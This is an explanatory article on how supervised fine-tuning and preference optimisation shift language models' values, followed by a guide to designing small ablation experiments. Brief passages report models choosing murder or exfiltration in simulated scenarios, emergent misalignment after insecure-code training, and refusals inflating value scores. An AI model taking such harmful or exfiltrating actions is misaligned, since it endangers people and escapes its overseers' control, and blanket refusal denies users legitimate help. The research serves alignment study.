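Bhatia and colleagues first fine-tuned each base model on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT models, and Alpaca contains instructions and responses that an older OpenAI model generated. On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat raised Llama 3 3B's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The run had about 6,000 steps and a checkpoint every 500, so most of the change had happened by the first checkpoint. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

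These shifts match the training data. In WildChat, 72.3% of the examples related to the test questions were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. Neither dataset's creators set out to teach a view on immigration.

However, "neutral" covers two kinds of answer. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples the researchers examined, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. A model that declines to talk about immigration gets the same score as one that explains both sides, so some of the 0.38 may reflect a habit of refusing. A fourth label for refusals would separate them from balanced discussions.

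### Ordinary and synthetic preference data

The second stage started from these fine-tuned models and used two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. Bhatia and colleagues found little change in values and suspected that the data had a small value gap. They measured the gap as the distance between the stance probabilities of the two responses in a pair:

$$g = \sqrt{\sum_s \big(p_w(s) - p_l(s)\big)^2}.$$

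If the chosen response has probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 for support, neutral and oppose, and the rejected one has 0, 0.1 and 0.9, the gap is 1.27, close to the maximum of 1.41. In both datasets, most pairs had a very small gap and differed mainly in style.

To test this explanation, the researchers built a dataset with a wide gap. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote one response in favour of a value and one against it for each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the dataset the supportive response was the preferred one, and in the other the labels were reversed. The table shows how much support changed in Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat. (The paper doesn't name the model for the UltraFeedback figures, but the surrounding text is about this one.)

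| Topic | Preference data | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | UltraFeedback | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration | Synthetic, support preferred | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Climate action | UltraFeedback | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate action | Synthetic, support preferred | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Abortion | UltraFeedback | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion | Synthetic, support preferred | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |

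DPO fits the explanation well, since it barely changed support on ordinary data but changed it a great deal on the synthetic data. PPO and SimPO don't fit it, because on immigration and climate action, training on UltraFeedback moved support further than training on the synthetic data did. The UltraFeedback runs were about six times as long, so the effect of even a small value gap may have accumulated.

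The UltraFeedback shifts are also hard to call minimal. SimPO's shift of 0.27 on climate action is larger than the 0.15 shift that the paper counts as a real effect of fine-tuning on Alpaca. A developer with a tolerance of 0.10 would reject the PPO and SimPO models on both immigration and climate action.

### Testing the explanations

Differences in learning rate seriously confound the comparison between methods. Bhatia and colleagues used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ for DPO and 5 × 10⁻⁷, one-twentieth as much, for PPO and SimPO. They took these settings from earlier work on each method, which is reasonable for training a good assistant, but it means DPO's larger shifts could come from larger updates rather than from its loss function.

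The full results cover 11 topics and several starting models. The next table averages the change in the preferred stance over all the topics.

| Starting model | Method | Support preferred: change in support | Opposition preferred: change in opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, SFT on WildChat | PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| | DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 |
| | SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B, SFT on WildChat | PPO | −0.02 | +0.01 |
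| | DPO | +0.44 | +0.23 |
| | SimPO | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| SFT on Alpaca | PPO | +0.05 | +0.36 |
| | DPO | +0.11 | +0.27 |
| | SimPO | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The last three rows have no model name because the paper's tables for Llama 3 3B and Qwen3 4B show identical drift magnitudes after SFT on Alpaca. At least one of the two tables must be wrong.

**PPO does not always preserve values.** Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to the KL penalty and report that a smaller penalty allowed more drift. But in the Alpaca results, PPO raised opposition by up to 0.54 and shifted it more than DPO did on 8 of the 11 topics. The starting model may matter as much as the penalty. A model trained on WildChat gives mostly neutral answers, so PPO would have few opinionated answers to reinforce. The reward model is another possible cause, because it may not have learned the intended preference. *Reward Models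 Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that ten leading open reward models differed significantly on several dimensions of human value.

**DPO can overturn a model's existing stance.** On abortion, it raised Llama 3 3B's probability of taking an opposing stance by 0.90, so the probability was at most 0.10 before training and at least 0.90 after. On average, DPO moved this model slightly further towards opposition than towards support. The paper concludes that DPO strengthens stances a model already leans towards and moves it only partway towards others, which fits the results for Qwen3 4B but not those for Llama 3 3B.

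DPO weights each pair by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so $h$ is 0 and every pair has the same weight, $\beta/2$. This contradicts the paper's explanation for the supposed asymmetry, which is that DPO's training signal is strongest when the reference model already finds the chosen response likely.

**The account of β runs against the usual one.** The paper says that a smaller β keeps a DPO model closer to its reference and that a larger one permits more drift. It says the opposite about PPO, although DPO's β comes from the same penalty. Suppose labellers prefer the chosen response with probability $p$. The DPO loss is then lowest when

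$$h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For $p = 0.9$, this gives $h = 22$ at β = 0.1 and $h = 4.4$ at β = 0.5, so a larger β requires a smaller departure from the reference model.

Bhatia and colleagues report that varying β confirmed their account, and they may be right. In the synthetic data the preferred stance always wins, so $p$ is effectively 1, the loss has no minimum at any finite distance, and every run ends while the loss could still fall. A larger β also increases the initial weight of each pair, which might move the model further in a short run. But the paper's β figure covers only three topics in one model, so it can't support a general rule for controlling drift.

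**The margin probably doesn't explain SimPO's modest shifts.** According to the paper, SimPO stops adjusting a model once the chosen response leads by the margin $\gamma$, but at that point the training signal is still at half its maximum strength. Changing $\gamma$ also made little difference to the drift, which would be odd if the margin were limiting it. The drift time for support on immigration is 0.34 in the text but 1.00 in the full table. If the table is right, support came near its peak only at the end of the run, and longer training might have moved the model further. The low learning rate is a simpler explanation for the modest shifts.

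The paper doesn't state how many training seeds it used, so readers can't use its confidence intervals to judge how much the results would differ if the researchers trained the same model again. The next experiment could be designed to measure this. However, in both WildChat models, DPO changed values most on the synthetic data.

### Evidence from other models

Josh Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the importance of SFT in Google DeepMind's 2026 Alignment Forum post *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. They fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual SFT data and compared them with the production models. The tests covered alignment dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, cheating on a coding task, and 50,000 real user prompts. The SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly.

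This suggests that the later stages, including reinforcement learning, added little to these properties. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of SFT and pretraining, because both models had gone through both stages. Individual answers could also have changed even though the overall rates were similar. The post warns against applying the result to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

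Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that deleting the SFT examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly badly as a way to remove it. A developer therefore can't infer a model's values from the filtered data and has to retest the model after filtering.

Preference optimisation did affect the values of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released every training stage. Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026), in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, tested the model at each stage with 43,960 requests that implicitly set one value against another, and ranked 265 values by how often the model's responses favoured them. The ranking changed most during the main supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage and during direct preference optimisation (DPO), and least during reinforcement learning. Safety-related values rose during SFT and then fell during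 DPO, even though the developers had curated the DPO data.

This result limits the claim that preference data doesn't change values, but it doesn't contradict the idea of a value gap. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a shorter account of the same research, Sun and colleagues used the dataset to predict how values would change during DPO, without training a model. They compared the model's internal activations on the chosen and rejected responses. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes, so the Olmo data evidently contained a usable signal about values.

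Refusals also complicate this study, because the highest-scoring answers for some values were consistently refusals. A model that declined more requests would therefore appear to hold all of those values more strongly. Sun and colleagues wrote a second test without such refusals. Changes in the values still tended to occur together, which suggests that refusal was only part of a broader shift in caution.

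### Values the training did not target

A training run can also change values that its designers weren't thinking about. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on 49 individual values from Anthropic's constitution and tested each model on 66 values. Before DPO, they fine-tuned the models on 19,748 examples from which they had removed anything relevant to those 66 values, so that this step wouldn't give the models a stance on them.

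Their score compares the change with the room available for it. If a model's adherence to a value goes from $a$ to $a'$, then

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a, \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a. \end{cases}$$

Suppose training a model to give blunt feedback raises its respect for users' autonomy from 0.60 to 0.70. This change scores 0.25 because the training closed a quarter of the remaining gap to 1. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 would score −0.25.

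In Qwen3 8B trained with DPO, the value being trained changed by 0.33 on average, and the other values changed by an average of 0.18 in either direction. Some of that 0.18 is noise, because random errors don't cancel in an average of absolute changes. But the side effects also followed a pattern, since the full sets of scores had an average rank correlation of 0.76 across four base models and two training methods. A checkpoint test should therefore include values that don't appear in the training data.

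### Wash-out tests

Once training has instilled a value, the next thing to establish is whether it lasts. In a wash-out test, the researcher continues training on harmless, unrelated data and measures how much of the effect disappears. If $m_{\text{base}}$ is the score before the value was instilled, $m_0$ the score just afterwards and $m_t$ the score after $t$ examples of unrelated training, the share lost is

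$$L_t = \frac{m_t - m_0}{m_{\text{base}} - m_0}.$$

If training cuts a harmful behaviour from 45% to 5% of cases and unrelated training then raises it to 25%, the unrelated training has undone half of the reduction.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran this test on two released versions of Qwen3 32B. Other researchers had trained both to follow a written specification based on a philosophy of impermanence, which aimed to make the model less self-interested. One version had only gone through SFT on responses that reflected the specification. The other had first gone through midtraining, in this case training on synthetic documents about the specification. The score was the average rate at which a model chose murder or exfiltration (smuggling out information) in simulated scenarios. It measures harmful behaviour, which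 is only indirect evidence about values.

Both versions were then trained on generic instructions paired with Qwen3 32B's own answers. At its worst point, the SFT-only version had lost 88% of the effect, and the midtrained version had lost 39%. Both versions improved on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, so a developer who checked only the model's abilities would have missed the loss.

The comparison used a single training seed for each version, and de la Fuente and Conmy treat it as strong evidence of the effect's direction, not a precise estimate of its size. Taking each curve's worst point also tends to exaggerate the loss because it picks out upward noise, so a checkpoint chosen in advance would be fairer. The test also doesn't show that midtraining itself made the behaviour last, because the midtrained version had received more training on the specification overall. A third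 version with an equal amount of extra SFT would be a useful control.

The order of the training data can matter as much as its content. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed 2,956 generic examples into the specification data from the start, the rate of harmful behaviour averaged 4% over three seeds. In earlier runs that added generic examples only afterwards, the rate was 41%, about the same as in the original model. The two results come from separate experiments, so the exact difference is uncertain. When unrelated training came afterwards, continuing to train the same LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) erased more of the behaviour learned from the specification data than training a new adapter or all the weights.

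Scoring errors and differences between sessions can distort comparisons between checkpoints. In their study, scoring with a GPT-4.1 judge gave a murder count about twice that of the final grading procedure, and the error varied between models. In another comparison, a gap of 0.083 between two models shrank to 0.002 when the researchers measured both in the same session. Researchers should therefore save the checkpoints, then run and score them together, including the original model each time.

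### Holding a value after an opposing opening

A trained value can also give way within a single conversation, without further training. Liu and colleagues tested this by training 64 versions of Qwen3 8B with DPO, each on a different set of six values, using 2,000 preference pairs per value. They then gave each model 300 scenarios in which one of its six values conflicted with a value outside the set.

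The model answered each scenario twice, first directly and then in a conversation that already contained a reply going against the trained value. This reply was presented as the model's own, and the user followed it with "Tell me more". The researchers measured how often a model that had followed its values in the direct answer still did so after the opposing reply. If a model followed its values in 240 of 300 scenarios at first, and in 150 of those 240 after the opposing reply, it kept to its values 62.5% of the time. Dividing by 240 instead of 300 prevents a model that learned its values better from automatically looking more robust.

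Liu and colleagues expected models to be more robust when their six values fitted together. They measured this fit, which they call coherence, as the average similarity between six persona vectors, one for each value. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average internal activations when it expresses a value and when it expresses the opposite. Coherence had a rank correlation of 0.43 with robustness. Similarity between the written descriptions of the values had a correlation of only 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

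The relationship is moderate, and the sampling probably made it look stronger. The researchers generated 100,000 random sets, divided the range of coherence into four equal bands and drew 16 sets from each. This gave unusually coherent and incoherent sets far more weight than a random sample would, which tends to raise a correlation.

Another possible explanation is that coherent sets hold up better simply because the model had more training on each behaviour. If six values are nearly the same, all 12,000 preference pairs teach much the same behaviour, whereas six very different values get only about 2,000 pairs each. Training additional models with more pairs for the incoherent sets would help separate the two explanations.

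## Designing a small training experiment with ablations

Several of these training results have more than one possible explanation because nobody trained the model needed to distinguish between them. For instance, De la Fuente and Conmy's midtrained version lost less of its trained behaviour, but it had also received more training on the specification. A researcher can sometimes fill a gap like this with one rented GPU, which is enough to train a few dozen small models and test a narrow claim if the comparisons are well chosen.

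### The smallest test that could fail

A minimal experiment uses the smallest model, dataset and set of runs that could prove the claim wrong. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), a study of grammar, comes close. It fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in three treatment conditions and a control, with five seeds each, for a total of 20 short training runs. The average shifts in grammatical preference were +0.73, −0.43 and −0.29 in the treatments and +0.03 in the control, and the predicted directions held in every seed.

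A model can also be too small for the effect to appear. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code to test whether they would then give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Only two did so with both training seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. A researcher who had tested only an 8-billion-parameter model would probably have concluded that the effect didn't exist.

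Suppose a developer claims that two training components, A and B, together preserve a model's support for users' autonomy through later, unrelated training. (The claim and the numbers here are invented.) The developer starts with an open model of about 1 billion parameters and trains it on 2,000 example answers that support the user's right to decide. Component A adds documents explaining why the model respects autonomy. Component B mixes 2,000 generic instructions with the example answers. The claim is wrong if a model with both components loses the value about as fast as one with neither, or if one component alone is enough to preserve it.

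Before testing this, the researcher should run a pilot that trains the model with neither A nor B, using five seeds, to check that wash-out training does damage they could prevent. That damage can be large or small. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), 60,000 chemistry samples weakened the alignment of every model, while harmless fine-tuning in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) left models about as aligned as before. A reasonable rule is to go ahead only if the share of autonomy choices rises by at least 0.30 during value training and falls by at least 0.20 during the wash-out. Otherwise the researcher needs a longer wash-out or a larger model.

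*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a similar rule, set before any fine-tuning. The researchers first ran their whole test on a published model already known to be misaligned. If the model had scored below 15% on broad misalignment, they would not have trained any models, because the test could not have shown a large reduction.

### What to fix before training

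The plan should name one primary outcome. Here it is how much the share of autonomy choices falls between the end of value training and the end of the wash-out, measured on 400 held-out scenarios with the options in both orders. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises choosing the primary measure before running any experiments and reporting a few secondary measures whether or not they are flattering. One useful secondary measure is the share just after value training, which shows whether the model learned the value at all.

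The plan also sets a tolerance, for example that the value counts as surviving if the share falls by no more than 0.15. The claim then passes if the 90% confidence interval for the fall is entirely below 0.15 with both components, and entirely above 0.15 with A alone and with B alone. If any of the three intervals includes 0.15, the result is inconclusive.

Exclusion rules are easier to defend if the researcher writes them before the experiment. The researcher might exclude a run if the machine fails or the training loss is no longer finite, then repeat it with the same seed. Krishnamachari advises never excluding a run because of its score on the outcome, and reporting how many runs were excluded. A higher crash rate in runs with component B than in the others is a finding about B.

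Finally, the plan states that each trained model counts as one observation. The claim is about training, so the sample size is the 20 trained models, not their 16,000 answers after the wash-out. Krishnamachari calls the mistake of counting each answer as an observation pseudoreplication. The researcher should reduce each training run to a single loss score and do the statistics on those scores.

### Controls

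The baseline is the starting model without the experiment's training, tested in the same session as the trained models. If it chooses autonomy in 50% of scenarios and the trained models do so in 90%, training has added 40 percentage points.

Some of that 0.40 gain may not come from the content of the training data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' preferences for particular animals shifted up or down even during fine-tuning on data with no intended preference. Preferences that were stronger at the start fluctuated more. A control model can account for such shifts if it receives the same amount of training on neutral data, followed by the same wash-out. If the control's share of autonomy choices rises from 0.50 to 0.55, only 0.35 of the gain comes from the value examples. If the control's share rises further during the wash-out, the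 wash-out data are not neutral.

The models in the main comparison also need equal amounts of training. Deleting component A would leave a model with less text to learn from, so the version without A gets gardening documents of the same length. The version without B gets the same 2,000 generic instructions, but before the value examples instead of among them. Replacing or altering a component is more common than removing it. Abramovich and Chechik (2025), in *AblationBench*, classified 230 ablations from published machine learning papers, and 59% were modifications.

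Each version also has to start from the original model. Some studies save money by training once and then switching off parts of the finished network. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) explains that this measures how much the finished model depends on a part, and that a model trained without the part might have learned to compensate for its absence.

A capability check guards against mistaking a damaged model for a stable one. For a small study, a short test of general knowledge, the share of unreadable answers and the share of refusals are enough. Control models can also help show which part of the training caused an effect, as in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). In this OpenAI study, the researchers replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations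 in which they rewarded traits such as honesty. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests than a model given the same amount of training on standard data. To separate the effect of the conversations from that of the reward, they trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. This model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the chosen traits improved on seven.

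The new model refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, which could have skewed the comparison. But it still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers looked only at prompts that neither model had refused.

Jagadeesh and colleagues used a weaker control in their test of persistence. After harmful fine-tuning, the average score on three broad alignment tests fell by 0.10 for the new model and by 0.36 for the comparison model. But the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so, as they acknowledge, any reinforcement learning might have protected the model equally well. Putting the equally trained baseline through the same harmful fine-tuning would have tested this.

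### Which combinations to train

Suppose the experiment on A and B gives these averages over five seeds.

| Components | Share after value training | Share after wash-out | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| A only | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| B only | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

A leave-one-out ablation starts from the full method and removes one component at a time. Without component A, the loss rises from 0.10 to 0.27, so A gets credit for 0.17. Without component B, it rises to 0.28, so B gets credit for 0.18. The credits add up to 0.35, although the two components together reduce the loss by only 0.20.

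An add-one-in ablation starts from the model with neither component and adds each one separately. This credits A with 0.02 and B with 0.03, a total of 0.05. Some studies add the components cumulatively instead, which makes the credits sum to 0.20, but the split then depends on the order. If A is added first, it gets 0.02 and B gets 0.18. If B is added first, it gets 0.03 and A gets 0.17.

The leave-one-out and add-one-in figures are both correct. Component A improves the result by 0.17 when B is already in use and by 0.02 when it isn't. But a developer who saw only the leave-one-out figures would expect A alone to prevent more than half of the loss, and one who saw only the add-one-in figures would probably abandon both components.

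A full factorial design trains a model with every combination of components, so two components require four combinations. It needs only one more combination than either of the simpler designs, and it gives the average effect of each component with and without the other.

| Design | Combinations trained | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Both, A only, B only | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
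| Add-one-in | Neither, A only, B only | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Full factorial (average effect) | All four | 0.095 | 0.105 | 0.20 |

The averages add up correctly, but no developer would ever see an improvement of 0.095 from A. The more informative result is the interaction, which measures how far the combined effect departs from the sum of the separate ones. With the formula in *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a study of recommendation software, it is

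$$I = L_{AB} - L_A - L_B + L_0 = 0.10 - 0.28 - 0.27 + 0.30 = -0.15,$$

where $L_0$ is the loss with neither component. If the effects simply added up, both components together would cut the loss by 0.05, to 0.25. The actual loss is 0.15 lower.

The standard error combines the noise in four averages. If results from different seeds have a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.03$ and each combination has $n = 5$ seeds, then

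$$\text{SE}(I) = \sqrt{\frac{4\sigma^2}{n}} = \frac{2 \times 0.03}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.027.$$

The 95% interval for the interaction runs from about −0.21 to −0.09, so the interaction is clearly real. Compared with using neither component, A alone has an estimated effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.019, so that effect could easily be noise. The claim also passes the test specified in advance, because the 90% intervals of about ±0.023 put the loss below 0.15 with both components and well above 0.15 with either one alone.

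Two components can pass that test without interacting. If the four losses had been 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, the developer would have needed both components to meet the tolerance, but each would have reduced the loss by 0.10 with or without the other.

Whether two components interact also depends on the scale. If the loss is 0.40 with neither component, 0.20 with either one alone and 0.10 with both, each component halves the loss regardless of the other. There is then no interaction in percentage terms, but the formula gives +0.10. The plan should therefore name the scale, even though it hardly matters in the main example, where applying the two percentage reductions in turn predicts a loss of 0.252 and adding them predicts 0.25.

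Real components can also look better alone than in combination. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to a small language model and measured its error in predicting text, not its values. One change, an extra gate in the attention layers, reduced the error by 0.019 when added alone to the baseline. It made no measurable difference on average across 16 combinations of the five changes (+0.002), so a researcher who had tested each change only on its own would have recommended it.

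### When there are more than two components

The number of combinations doubles with each new component, so five components need 32. But a factorial design needs fewer runs than separate experiments for the same precision, because each run contributes to the estimate for every component. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum*, a trial protocol with five components, calculates that a factorial trial needs 512 participants, while five separate experiments would need 2,560. Here, the 20 runs estimate the average effects of A and B with a standard error of 0.013 each, and two separate experiments would need 40 runs to match that.

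Psychotherapy researchers have long run dismantling trials, which are leave-one-out ablations of a treatment. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* proposes replacing one such trial of therapy for depression with a factorial design, in which each patient would receive one of the eight combinations of three components.

A fractional factorial design saves more runs by training only a balanced selection of the combinations, but it makes some effects impossible to tell apart, a problem called aliasing. Suppose the developer adds a useless component C, and the researcher trains only four of the eight combinations: A alone, B alone, C alone and all three. Because C does nothing, the losses are 0.28, 0.27, 0.30 and 0.10. The average is 0.20 with C and 0.275 without it, so C appears to prevent a loss of 0.075. This apparent effect is actually half the interaction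 between A and B. More seeds would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Larger fractions confound effects less severely. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four components of a coding agent with 8 of the 16 combinations in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*. This design separates each component's own effect from every two-way interaction, but it mixes the two-way interactions with one another in pairs. Sengupta's design, which uses 16 of 32 combinations, also separates the two-way interactions from one another, but it mixes each with a three-way interaction.

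A claim that two components work together is about their interaction, so testing it requires a full factorial design for those two. A fractional design is better suited to screening a longer list. *CONCORD-Rec* makes a sensible compromise for its four components by training all eight combinations of three of them, then adding the fourth only to the best and most informative ones.

### How many seeds

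Results can vary widely between seeds. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instruction data, using five seeds for each setup. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in seed ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Randomness in the models' answers may explain some of that gap, but even if every answer were an independent draw, it would produce an average range of only about 0.05 across five models.

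In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks interpreting small differences in accuracy between training recipes before they trained one recipe three times, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They estimate that training variance is about twice the sampling error usually reported for a test of that size. This check invalidated five conclusions they had already written down, and they advise repeating a recipe with different seeds before running ablations.

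Those scores measure accuracy, not values, and seed noise differs between outcomes even within one study. For example, all three Greek models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, whatever the seed. A researcher therefore has to measure the spread across seeds on the outcome the experiment will use.

For a comparison between two combinations, the number of seeds needed in each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ at the 5% level is roughly

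$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

An interaction needs twice as many because it combines the noise of four averages instead of two. With $\sigma = 0.03$, this gives the following numbers.

| Smallest effect worth detecting | Seeds per combination, two-way comparison | Seeds per combination, interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.03 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.02 | 36 | 71 |

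The formula slightly underestimates the number of seeds needed for very small samples, so it is wise to add one or two to the figures at the top of the table. Five seeds per combination can reliably detect an interaction of about 0.08. They are enough for the example because the effect is large, but Krishnamachari recommends at least ten as a general rule. Showing that A has an effect of 0.02 on its own would take 36 seeds. For a 90% chance of detection, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need 11 seeds per recipe for their largest effect and 40 for one about half as big, but they didn't have the resources to run either number.

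The estimate of $\sigma$ is imprecise because it comes from a handful of runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from their three scores, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. For a five-seed pilot that gives 0.03, the interval runs from 0.018 to 0.086. Pooling the spread within all four combinations of the main experiment narrows this to between 0.022 and 0.046, provided the noise is similar in each. If the pilot estimate is uncertain, the plan should use a value from the upper part of its interval.

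Repeated runs are hard to replace for estimating noise. Sengupta first estimated it from the spread of the effects in a single set of runs and got a standard deviation of about 0.020. Repeating the runs with a second seed showed that it was actually 0.0036, so the first estimate had hidden several small but real effects. In *SHARD* (2026), the researchers lacked the resources to retrain their models, so they sampled new answers five times from the same trained model, and they acknowledge that this doesn't replace retraining.

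Two seeds are better than one, but their results can differ. Three of the 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested became significantly misaligned with one seed but not the other. A study with a single seed would have classified each of these three as affected or unaffected largely by chance.

Every combination should use the same five seeds, so that each seed fixes the same order of training examples wherever the data allow it. This may not reduce the noise much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports standard deviations in prediction error of 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did and 0.0072 when only the order did. Each figure comes from just five models, but fixing one source of randomness seems to leave most of the variation in place. The number of seeds should also be final before the results arrive, because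 a researcher who keeps adding seeds until the interval excludes zero will often find an effect that isn't there.

### What to release

A stranger should be able to rerun the experiment without writing to the researcher. The release needs the following items.

| Item | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Training, wash-out and test data, with a hash of each file | Confirming that the files are identical |
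| A configuration file for every run | Repeating the exact settings and software versions |
| The list of seeds, including failed and excluded runs | Checking that no run has disappeared |
| Checkpoints after value training and after the wash-out | Testing the models without retraining them |
| Every raw answer | Rescoring the results with different rules |
| The judge's exact version and prompt | Repeating any scores that came from a judge |
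| One command that rebuilds the tables | Tracing each published number to its source |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. It changes if even one character does, so it can show whether two evaluations used the same files. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), a study of models that correct computer programs, the same checkpoint scored 0.137 in one evaluation and 0.1386 in another because the test files differed slightly. For a later comparison across training seeds, the researchers used identical files and a single, hash-verified copy of the evaluation code for all six checkpoints.

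Researchers can also use hashes to check the training itself. Sengupta compared hashes of the first batch of data to confirm that runs with the same seed received identical batches. Comparing runs with different seeds is just as useful. If the seeds should shuffle the data differently but the first batches match, the code may be ignoring the seed.

The release should include the original dated plan and a note of any changes. If the checkpoints are too large to host, the adapters from LoRA training and the exact version of the starting model are usually enough.

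### A budget

The example needs 80 training stages, each a round of either value training or wash-out training. The budget includes a small check of learning rates so that a badly tuned setting doesn't handicap any combination.

| Purpose | Runs | Training stages |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate check, value training only | 3 rates × 4 combinations | 12 |
| Pilot with neither component | 5 seeds | 10 |
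| Main experiment | 4 combinations × 5 seeds | 40 |
| Neutral-data control | 5 seeds | 10 |
| Reserve for failed runs | | 8 |
| Total | | 80 |

If a stage takes half an hour on one GPU that rents for $3 an hour, training costs about $120. Testing the saved models on forced choices adds a few GPU-hours and needs no judge. As a second method, the researcher could collect 100 free-text answers from the starting model and from each of the 25 main and control models at both checkpoints, then have a judge compare every answer with a reference text in both orders, which takes 10,200 calls. Ho and colleagues paid $5 to $7 for about 650 calls to a cheap model, so the judge calls would cost roughly $100.

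The cost of training rises roughly in proportion to the size of the model, so using an 8-billion-parameter model would raise the training bill to nearly $1,000. Commercial fine-tuning services are another option, but they are also expensive. In June 2025, Fraser and colleagues paid $17.42 or $37.95, depending on the dataset, to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini once on about 14,600 examples for five epochs. At those prices, the main experiment and the neutral control would cost between $870 and $1,900. OpenAI also did not disclose the training method. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini became less harmful, while the open models became more harmful. Fraser and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added its own safety measures. Such measures would make it impossible to isolate the effect of A or B.

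If money runs short, the free-text test is the first thing to cut. Dropping from five seeds to two would save 24 of the 40 stages in the main experiment, but the standard error of the interaction would rise from 0.027 to 0.042, and too few runs would remain to estimate the noise properly.

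## How ablations of training objectives mislead

To ablate a training objective, researchers replace the loss function, for example DPO's with SimPO's, and try to keep the rest of the training the same. They can wrongly credit the new loss for a smaller shift in the model's values if something else changed along with the loss, or if the experiment was too noisy to support that conclusion.

A well-documented case comes from *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), which used the OXRL training framework for about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The main test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. OXRL doesn't measure values, so its scores are evidence only about method.

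Li compared eight training methods across model sizes and, separately, trained the 1.5B model with 20 DPO-type objectives, including DPO itself, using five seeds for each. Li concluded that none of the variants was significantly better than DPO, and that the ranking of methods reversed between the small models and the 7B model. The table shows the reversal (IPO and KTO are relatives of DPO).

| Method | 1.5B, strict scoring | 7B, strict scoring | 7B, lenient scoring |
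|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

### Rankings that depend on answer format

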